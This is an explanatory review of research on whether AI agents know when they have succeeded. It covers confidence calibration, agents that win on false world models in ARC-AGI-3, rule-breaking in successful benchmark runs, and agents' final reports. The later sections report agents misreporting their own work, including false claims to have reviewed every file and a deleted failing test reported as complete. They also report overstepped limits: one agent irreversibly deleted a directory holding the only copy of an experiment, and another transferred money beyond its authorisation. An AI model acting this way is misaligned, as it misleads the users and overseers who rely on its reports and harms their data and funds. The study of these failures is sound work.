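This also limits how well the method transfers to new tasks. When the researchers trained it on a different set of exam questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, its AUROC was the same as with direct training, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.50. The warning signs still separated successes from failures equally well, but the method's estimated chances of success were far too high. Training on seven varied datasets worked better. On GAIA, which was not among them, this version had an ECE of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for one trained on GAIA itself, although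 its AUROC was lower (0.65 against 0.69).

### Rewarding accurate confidence at every step

Another approach is to train the agent to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5 7B report at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. Once the run had ended, each step earned a reward based on the Brier score:

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

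Here c is the confidence at that step, and Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent earns the most on average by reporting its honest estimate. If the true chance of success is 30%, reporting 30% earns an average of 0.79, while reporting 90% earns 0.43.

The model attempted each task six times, and training compared every step with the average for that task:

A = (Y − average Y) + (r − average r)

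Training makes outputs with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The full reward also included small terms for using the right format and for avoiding extreme or uniform confidence.

In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, four versions of this training reduced ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without lowering the agent's success rate. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054, while always reporting 5.7% would have given a score of 0.054.

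Discrimination also improved, though not as much. AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara separated differences between tasks from differences between attempts at the same task. The agent had become better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. The formula may explain this. If all six attempts fail, the first term is zero for each of them, but the second still favours lower confidence, so the agent learns to expect failure on that kind of task from the first step without learning what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. Such an agent could help an operator decide which tasks to give to a person, but not when to abandon an attempt and start again.

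In TextWorld, another text-based game, the agent got better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Each live version used only one training run, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

Measuring confidence over all steps can also overstate how well a model predicts its own success. When Hathidara trained models on recorded runs, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld and from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld. But a predictor that used only the step number and output length reached 0.79 and 0.86. Failed runs tend to last longer, so a late step is itself a sign of failure.

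### A probe for every turn

MTCal, the remedy for persuasion in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small neural network to estimate confidence from its activations. The researchers first group the answers at each turn by the model's original confidence. The network then learns to predict the accuracy of each answer's group, by minimising the average over all conversations and turns of:

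(accuracy of the group − c)²

If answers with about 80% confidence at the second turn are right only half the time, the network learns to assign such answers about 50% confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on the first set of trivia questions, this reduced the error after persuasion from 26% to 2%. Across all three models and all three sets of questions, the error stayed below 10% at each of the first two turns, and training on one set carried over well to the others.

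The overall accuracy of the estimates improved less. On the first set, Llama's Brier score fell from 0.22 to 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always reporting 50%. The network can correct general overconfidence in a group of answers by predicting the group's average accuracy, without having to separate right answers from wrong ones within the group.

Zhang and colleagues also used these estimates to choose the model's words, favoring those with higher estimated confidence and taking the model's first answer into account in later turns. This kept Llama's accuracy relatively stable under persuasion but slowed its responses.

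### Do single-answer methods work for whole runs?

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) adapted three kinds of confidence score to whole agent runs without training a new model. They tested the scores on function-calling tasks and on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

The first kind of estimate uses token probabilities. One version takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each action, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L), where L is the number of tokens. It then combines the actions' scores by taking the average, the lowest, the first or the last. The second kind asks the model to judge its own finished run. The third compares the run with three new attempts at the same task. For example, if one run uses the tools for lookup, search and booking, and another uses lookup, search and cancellation, they share two of the four tools used across both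 runs and score 0.5.

| Kind of score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| Self-review | One model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three runs | 0.60 |
| Agreement between actions | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | Three runs and three model calls | 0.69 |

These averages are optimistic because they use whichever version worked best for each model and dataset, which an operator would not know in advance. Token probabilities were especially unpredictable. For GPT-4o mini, the lowest token probability in a run predicted success fairly well on retail tasks, with an AUROC of 0.72. On telecom tasks, the same score had an AUROC of 0.24, so failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones. Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5.

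Self-review took little compute and often worked well. Each model was asked whether it had succeeded, and the probability it gave to "true" was used as its confidence. The AUROC of this score was between 0.75 and 0.85 on the function-calling tasks and between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks, though the airline figures are imprecise because there were only 50 tasks.

Agreement between runs can be misleading because agents can repeat their mistakes. GPT-4o mini succeeded on 11% of telecom tasks, so when its runs agreed, they had usually all failed, and agreement between outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore recommend testing any score on the model and task it will be used for. They calculated every score after the run had finished, so their results don't show whether the same signals could be used to stop an agent before it makes a harmful mistake.

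## Can an agent succeed with a wrong understanding of its environment?

An agent can be confident and successful and still have a wrong *world model*, which is its working account of how the environment responds to its actions. A wrong world model can lead to success if the actions the agent bases on it happen to work, as happened when agents repaired simulated organisms after diagnosing the wrong fault. The mistake may become visible only when a later task requires different actions.

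### Games without instructions

Some of the clearest examples come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation built to test how agents learn in unfamiliar surroundings. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nobody tells the agent what these actions do or how to win.

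Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial, and the designers accept that random play sometimes wins it. In the game ls20, a random player wins the first level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, and the designers check that a million random steps don't win them. People can learn the games without training. For each game, at least two of ten testers completed every level.

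The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a good human player:

Level score = (human's actions ÷ agent's actions)²

An agent that takes 100 actions where the human takes 10 scores 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

In May 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But the earlier replays are still useful because they make it possible to follow a wrong theory from one level to the next.

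ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared the models' reasoning with a winning strategy that staff had written for each game. Coding agents made the comparisons, and a person checked the findings. In the most common failure, a model saw what an action did but didn't understand what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus knew by step 4 that one key rotated a container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to reproduce a target pattern. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. For example, GPT-5.5 treated ls20, which is about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout.

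### Winning a level on a false theory

The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that a click teleports the character it controls. According to ARC Prize, Opus won because this misreading happened to work on a forgiving level.

The foundation describes the second character as one the player can switch to, so a click probably passes control from one character to the other. That would explain how the false theory survived. Under both theories, when the agent clicks on the second character, it then controls a character in that spot. The only difference is at the agent's previous position, which would be empty after a teleport but still occupied after a switch.

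The second level required the agent to match shapes and push objects. Opus extended its earlier theory about clicking into a rule that it should click each target to fill it. It never recovered, and it scored 2.04% for the whole game. An evaluator who looked only at the first level would have recorded a success.

GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. In ka59, it correctly identified the two outlines and the second character but never committed to a plan based on them. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Both models scored close to zero, but Opus probably needed a test that could refute its theory, while GPT-5.5 probably needed to act on the best theory it had.

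The contrast may reflect differences between the runs more than differences between the models. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the foundation studied it in a separate run, with a prompt meant to elicit more explicit descriptions of what it saw and planned. Such a prompt could itself lead a model to list more possibilities.

A month later, Opus 4.8 behaved much like GPT-5.5. It cleared the first three levels of the game dc22, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, cycling through five theories that contradicted one another (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

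The two accounts also differ on Opus 4.7. In May, the foundation wrote that the model had correctly understood the mirrored movement in ar25 by step 4. In June, it wrote that the model had needed 136 actions to win the same level by brute force and had never put the rule into words. The accounts may describe different runs, but if they describe the same one, even people with the full replay and the model's reasoning found it hard to tell whether the model had understood the level.

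An agent can also fail a level despite having understood the previous one. The second level of ar25 introduces a mirror line that the player can move. Opus 4.7 discovered this at step 227 but then started believing in imaginary rules about punching holes. Its understanding of the first level could have been correct but not enough for the second.

### When the environment catches the mistake

In ordinary work, an agent can often succeed despite a mistake because something in the environment exposes the mistake. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, carried out tasks in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The software and terminal runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

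Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. Language models then judged whether the agent acknowledged the mistake in its later reasoning.

In software runs that contained a mistake, the agents' reasoning missed it in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. In terminal tasks, which the paper calls "computer use", agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a coding agent can use tests to see whether its change works. An agent that wrongly believes a function returns a list may edit the code until a failing test passes, without ever working out that its belief caused the failure.

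The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by adding or removing feedback. The terminal tasks may simply have been harder, and the paper describes its comparisons between task types as directional. Agents can also correct mistakes without commenting on them, so the 76% may overstate how often they failed to notice their mistakes.

Agents that noticed a mistake were hardly more likely to solve the task than those that didn't. Coding agents solved it in 76% of cases either way, and terminal agents in 18% of cases when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. (The coding agents' overall success rate was 72%, so this analysis must cover a slightly different set of runs.) An agent may see that a command has failed without knowing which of its beliefs led to the failure.

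Choosing between several finished attempts worked better. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to find mistakes in trajectories, then used it to pick the most promising attempt at each task. This raised success on a set of terminal tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On software tasks, Scout raised success only from 75.6% to 78.0%, perhaps because most of its training examples came from terminal tasks.

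The terminal test had 89 tasks, so the gain there is only seven or eight tasks. This method also discards bad runs instead of repairing them, so it helps little when a failed attempt has already cancelled a customer's ticket.

### Finding the original misunderstanding

The first mistake in a run was often one of understanding. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Failed or repeated commands were more common overall, but they mostly resulted from earlier mistakes. A coding agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Part of this difference must come from the tasks, since an agent working on a task that is too hard for it will make many mistakes in a row, but agents that kept acting on the same false belief could also produce this pattern.

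In about 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so the end of a run rarely reveals the problem. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to read whole trajectories of failed runs and find the first mistake. The best result was 27% for software tasks and 32% for terminal tasks. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake about half the time. These low figures are also a reason for caution about the ARC-AGI-3 replays, because coding agents did the first reading of them.

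Some wrong beliefs don't affect the result. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. It treated the files as disposable, but the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded, and the run still counted as solved because the scoring didn't depend on whether the deleted files were needed.

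Such cases were rare. Between 3 and 14 of more than a thousand solved runs contained an irreversible destructive action, depending on which model judged them. But the damage in a single case can far outweigh the value of the completed task.

### Successes that broke the rules

Breaches of procedure are much more common. *Beyond Task Completion* found rule-breaking or misinformation in many successful τ-bench runs. It asked six yes-or-no questions about each run: whether the agent followed the company's policy, described the policy correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A single "no" disqualified a successful run.

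| | Retail: all successes | Retail: no violation | Airline: all successes | Airline: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes involved a violation, compared with 76–78% of Mistral's. In retail, Mistral did better than Kimi when only the result counted, but worse when the procedure counted too.

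GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. The researchers read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and agreed with 94–95% of its verdicts. This check can reveal false alarms but not violations that GPT-5 missed.

In one of GPT-5's runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", but then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary that called her a Gold member. It received full marks because it had retrieved the profile and left the database unchanged. The colleague might have granted her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

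The agent seems to have had a wrong belief about the customer, but it may instead have repeated her claim without considering whether it was true. In another case, Kimi told a customer that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. would leave at 5 p.m., even though, according to the paper, it had converted the time correctly in its reasoning. It booked the right flight, so the run counted as a success.

In a third case, the benchmark itself was at fault. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket and offered her a new booking, which she accepted. The simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The benchmark's answer key included no change to the database, so making the booking would have earned a score of zero, even though the agent had correctly understood that the airline's rules allowed it.

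### Is breaking a rule a sign of misunderstanding?

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher rate of violations. It analyzes 424 τ²-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini using AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check each run against them. Claude broke at least one procedure in 48 of the 58 runs in which it had a perfect score.

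Many of these violations were trivial. The most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. It made up 449 of the 723 instances that AgentPex recorded for Claude and occurred in 128 of its 140 runs, so it may account for most of the 48.

In one run, a customer asked Claude to find and cancel duplicate bookings, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex still marked it down for remarking that her itinerary "now makes more sense" and for not looking up the reservations afterwards. AgentPex based the second criticism on a plan that its own language model had predicted for the task. Checking would have been sensible, since a cancellation can fail without an error message, but skipping the check doesn't show that Claude had misunderstood anything.

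Sharma and colleagues ask whether some disobedience is useful or a fault. In 11 cases, Claude added up prices in its message although the instructions required a calculator tool. If the sum was right, this saved time. In seven more serious cases, o4-mini changed a customer's account without checking the customer's identity. Even then, the agent may have known the rule and not applied it. AgentPex can also count one mistake several times, because an instruction may appear in more than one of its rule lists.

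False statements are better evidence of a wrong belief than skipped steps are. Kimi, for example, told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation period that did not exist. In the airline runs from *Beyond Task Completion*, false statements about policy or data made up about 35% of GPT-5's violations, 55% of Mistral's and 65% of Kimi's. But an agent can reason correctly and still make a false statement, as in the flight-time case.

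Conversely, an agent can follow every procedure and still misunderstand its task, for instance by opening the fare rules as instructed but misreading them. *Beyond Task Completion* acknowledges that its checks can't detect flawed reasoning that happens to produce correct behaviour.

### When success is good evidence

Success is good evidence of understanding when an agent with a wrong theory would probably have failed. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent understands a game. If agents that understand the game win the first level 90% of the time and those that don't win it 45% of the time, a win raises the evaluator's estimate only to 67%. If the win rates on the second level are 90% and 5%, a second win raises it to 97%.

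Evaluators can catch more wrong beliefs by varying the tasks. An airline agent that believes basic economy tickets can never be cancelled will pass every test in which the right answer is to refuse, but it will fail when a customer asks to cancel within 24 hours of booking, which the airline allows. Tests in which the database should stay unchanged are especially weak evidence, because an agent can pass them with almost any understanding of the situation.

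Good results on a few tasks may also depend on help that suits only those tasks. Researchers working with the ARC Prize Foundation built harnesses around three of the ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested the harnesses on other games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0% on another. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both.

A new level is most informative if it distinguishes between theories that the previous level could not. The second level of ka59 did this, because clicking on the targets no longer worked. But to test only whether an agent has understood the old rules, a designer would have to change the layout without adding rules. Otherwise, a failure may just mean that the agent hasn't learned the added rules yet.

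The agent should also not be the only one choosing the checks. Suppose a coding agent believes an airline charges its change fee once per booking, when the fee is per passenger. If the agent writes its own test, it will probably use the same belief to calculate the expected fee, and the test will pass. A test with two passengers on one booking, written by someone who knows the fare rules, would expose the mistake.

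By these standards, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are much stronger evidence than Opus 4.7's win on ka59. Astra completed the later levels of games it had not seen before, and the game software determined whether it had won. In its more successful harness, it also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which would be very hard by trial and error. But as ARC Prize points out, these games have fixed rules and definite goals. Success in them can't show whether an agent would recognise that a directory it is about to delete contains the only copy of someone's experiment.

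## Do agents' final reports match what they did?

People who delegate work to an agent rarely read the whole trajectory. They usually read the closing message, in which the agent might claim to have reviewed every file and fixed the bug. That message is weak evidence, because the instructions already describe what a finished job would look like, and a model can use them to write a convincing summary without doing the work or checking the result.

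### Comparing claims with the transcript

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. In one, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs, and in another it plans a software team's work from 519 documents. In the other three, it reviews 100 to 221 code files, for example to decide whether a payments service is ready for release. The agent writes a one-page brief and states how it scoped its review. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files.

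They ran 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok-4.6, 20 times on each task, though Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. A program then searched the tool results for lines that occur in only one file, and counted a file as opened if it found at least one such line from it. When an agent had left files unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report with the list of those files and classified what the agent had told the user.

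| What happened | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32.1% | – | 32.4% |
| Agent admitted the gap | 13.3% | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Agent did not mention the gap | 18.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Agent falsely claimed a full review | 35.9% | 52.8% | 58.2% |

Agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report misled the user by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unread files. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full.

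Failing to mention skipped work is less serious than falsely claiming to have done it, but the two can be hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6-terra wrote truthfully that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them. Readers who doubt that such wording should count as misleading can use the lower figure of 52.8%. The test was lenient in another respect, because it counted a run as complete if the agent had opened every file. GPT-5.6-sol's run met that standard even though it reported reading all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of their lines.

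The rate of missed defects was 58.2% in runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, against 32.4% in runs that opened every file. The false claim itself doesn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted a gap missed even more, though many of those admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. The most important factor was whether the agent had read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read those lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. An honest admission still helps the user, who would have no reason to check the remaining files after reading a false claim.

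The rates may not apply to ordinary reviews, because Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. Every proprietary model could fit all the files in its context, so those models did not leave files unread for lack of space. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91% of incomplete reviews, but this consistency doesn't show that its verdicts were correct.

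### What happens when agents delegate

An agent can also hand parts of a review to subagents, which are helper agents with their own contexts. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models with an instruction either to do this or to work alone:

| | Alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
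| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46% | 31% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. The last row, which follows from the two above it, is more encouraging, because a user would have received a third fewer misleading reports. Honest admissions also fell, from 66 to 12. Perhaps delegation mostly helped the agent complete reviews whose gaps it would otherwise have admitted.

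The main agent may also lack information about the remaining gaps. It typically receives a subagent's summary instead of the full trajectory, so it can repeat a false claim by mistake. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged this problem in Opus 5, which can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

### Claiming success when the failure is visible

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that control robot arms. They gave 30 simulated tasks, such as building a house from a picture or finding a fake coin with a balance, to Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra). An episode continues after the robot reaches the goal, so the agent has to decide when it has finished. A separate program scores the result, and the agent doesn't see the score.

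Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. Both also claimed it in nearly all their successful episodes, so their claims were weak evidence of success. Claude Code succeeded about 70% of the time, and about 74% of its claims were true. For a reader who knew its usual success rate, a claim should therefore have raised confidence by only about four percentage points. For Codex, the increase was from about 72% to 78%. Episodes without a claim were rare but far more informative, since nearly all of them were failures.

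The agents often had the evidence they needed. For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues showed a fresh judge only the final images that the agent had already received. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex's judge was the same underlying model with an empty context, so the model could often see the failure when its only job was to look for one. (These rates need to be read alongside the judge's false alarms, since a judge that rejected everything would catch every false claim.)

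An agent can therefore have evidence in its context and not use it. To notice a failure, it has to compare the last image with the original goal, but it may instead treat the end of its plan as the end of the task. The models that diagnosed simulated organisms had a similar weakness. In RUIBench, Claude Code made about 70% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex about 92%. On a real robot, one Claude Code program placed three dominoes and declared the task complete without checking their spacing.

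Automatic checks on single actions hardly helped. Bai and colleagues added checks that told the agent whether each grasp or placement had worked, though a robot can place every block successfully and still build the wrong house. The share of failed episodes that ended in a claim of completion fell from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16), and to 75.0% (15 of 20) when the software also retried failed actions. But each condition had only 60 episodes, and the number of false claims barely changed.

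False claims are also common when a task spans several devices. *DevicesWorld* (Li, Geng et al., 2026) tested five agent systems on tasks that span phones, desktop computers and a simulated smart home. No system completed more than 12.5% of the tasks. In 58.3% of failed runs, the agent wrongly declared the task complete, and for GPT-5.5 the figure was 75.0%. Some agents had skipped a required part, confused one device with another or never confirmed that a result had been saved.

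The remaining failed runs ended when the agent used up its budget of steps or time, which makes the systems hard to compare on honesty. Only 38.1% of Qwen3.7-Plus's failed runs ended in a false declaration, but that figure is low mostly because the agent was often still working when the budget ran out.

### Completing a task and declaring it complete

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and fail to recognise that it has succeeded. For example, it may switch on a lamp as instructed, then keep walking around the house until it runs out of steps. Ordinary outcome scoring may record this as a failure, just as if the agent had never found the lamp.

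Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, separate the two abilities with 1,000 short tasks in simulated houses. The agent sees only a first-person image at each step and gets no message about whether its actions worked. It has to end the task with a report, which a program compares with the true state of the house. Each run gets two scores:

W = 1 if the house is in the required state at the end, otherwise 0

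B = 1 if W = 1 and the agent has ended with a correct report, otherwise 0

The average of W − B is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal but did not correctly report it. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs, but Doubao's B score was 37.1% and InternVL's was 17.4%.

The gap between W and B captures only one direction of error. An agent that reported success at the end of every run would have a gap of zero, because its report would be correct whenever it reached the goal, but it would also make a false claim every time it failed. Chen and colleagues therefore count false reports and missing reports separately. False reports were prominent among the failures of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4, while InternVL and the standard version of Qwen3-VL-32B often ran out of steps without reporting anything.

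Better execution did not always come with better judgement. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B reached the goal less often than the standard version (30.7% against 39.2%) but had a higher B score (26.4% against 18.9%). When Chen and colleagues gave agents feedback on their actions, completion improved broadly, but reporting improved only in models whose reports already tended to match the state of the house. Of the ten models in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest scores and a gap of only 1.3 points. Most of the others were small or have since been overtaken.

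### The right decision with unfinished work

A report's sound reasoning can also reassure the reader even though the agent hasn't carried out its decision. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In half of the tasks, the agent received a single assignment and no further instructions. For these tasks, *Bank-World* graded the agent's main decision separately from the actions needed to carry it out.

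The agents reached an acceptable decision in 574 of 800 attempts, but in 173 of these, or 30%, they did not complete the required actions. The share was between 26% and 38% for every model. Three of the 25 tasks account for almost half of the 173 cases, so the average may reflect those tasks as much as banking work in general.

In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returned payments and charge a processing fee for each. In 27 of 32 attempts, it deducted the fees from the credits and then charged them again. In 23 of those attempts, the customer received $14,597.89 instead of $14,942.09. Each entry might look reasonable in a summary, and only a check of the final balance would reveal the double charge.

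Agents also acted before they had permission. In one attempt at a task with a simulated colleague, Gemini read that its revised request was still pending and then transferred $51,800, although the bank had authorised only $43,650. Bank-World shows that checking only whether the agent decided correctly can miss a large share of the failures. It does not measure how often the agents' closing messages concealed such mistakes.

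### False reports in ordinary use

Severe cases seem much rarer in everyday work than in these tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. This figure isn't directly comparable with OverclaimBench's because it covers all sessions, including those where the agent had nothing to hide, and leaves out milder cases.

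Even occasional false reports take time to sort out. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, by Zhang (2026), studied cases from real sessions in which the agent later admitted that its report was wrong. Overstated success was the most common problem. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of response and execution time. The sample excludes false reports that nobody questioned, which may do more harm.

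False reports can also mislead people who are looking for them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and "very tentative" test of Claude Fable 5.2 in which automatic graders flagged some of the model's solutions as cheating. After reading the model's explanations, peralice first suspected that the graders were wrong. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code.

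### Is a false report a lie?

In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it. They do not test for deception and draw no conclusion about intent. To deceive, an agent must in some sense have the truth available and write the report so that the reader will believe something else. An agent may have the evidence in its context and still not use it, as the robot tasks show.

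Some false reports look more like misreading. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, then wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar proof and described the version it expected, in which case its report was false but it was not hiding an error it had noticed.

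One of the real coding sessions is harder to explain this way. The agent had to convert a set of tests and deleted one that was failing. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning shortly before writing its summary, but the summary listed the conversion as complete with a green tick. The agent also noted in its reasoning that most of the core functionality remained intact, so it may have judged the deletion too minor to report.

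Smyth and colleagues propose two ways training could produce such reports without any plan to deceive, though they tested neither. If graders see only the final message, a model may score lower for admitting a gap than for claiming the work is complete, so training would reward the false claim. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, and so never learned to distinguish doing the work from saying they had done it.

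They also report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have had some effect, since there was no version without it to compare. Admitting that a task is impossible is also different from admitting to skipping part of a long but feasible one.

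## What do a model's activations show that its text does not?

An agent's final report can omit something its written reasoning mentions, such as a deleted test, and the reasoning can leave things out too. Researchers have used models' activations to find influences on behaviour that the text doesn't reveal, but have had less success using them to tell whether an agent is right.

### How researchers read activations

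A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer's activations for a token form a list of numbers, or *vector*. In Llama 3.1 70B, each vector has 8,192 numbers.

To compare two vectors, they often calculate the *cosine similarity*, which depends on the vectors' directions and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96.

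To find a direction for a concept, researchers average the activations from texts that involve the concept and subtract the average activation for other texts. They can then measure how far a new activation extends in that direction, which is called its *projection*. A high projection suggests that the concept is relevant to the text the model is processing, but not that the concept affects what the model does next.

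To test for an effect, researchers *steer* the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it runs, then check whether its behaviour changes.

### Has the agent settled on an approach?

*When Agents Commit Too Soon* looked in a model's activations for signs that an agent had settled. Llama 3.1 70B answered 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each. Half the questions were easy comparisons, and half required finding and combining several facts. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token the model wrote in step 4 of each run, then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of runs of the same question and averaged the results.

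If ten runs with some randomness produce nearly the same activations, the model may have settled into one way of handling the question, which the paper calls *representational commitment*. The researchers measured how much behaviour varied by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by its mean.

When runs of the same question had more similar activations at step 4, their lengths were also more similar. Across the 94 questions with enough data, the correlation between activation similarity and variability in run length was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the differences in variability. The researchers searched 55 combinations of step and layer to find this result, but it remained statistically significant after they corrected for the search. The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 72B (−0.65) and Phi-3 (−0.36), and in Llama on a set of yes-or-no questions (−0.83).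 The layer with the strongest correlation differed between models.

Much of the association arises because runs that retrieve the same documents are processing the same text, which makes their activations similar and probably makes them behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text, which can be read from the trajectories, predicted variability better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. Once the researchers accounted for this similarity, the activations added almost nothing to the prediction.

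The association also disappeared on hard questions, where the correlation was −0.02, compared with −0.57 on easy ones. An operator would probably find a warning most useful on hard questions.

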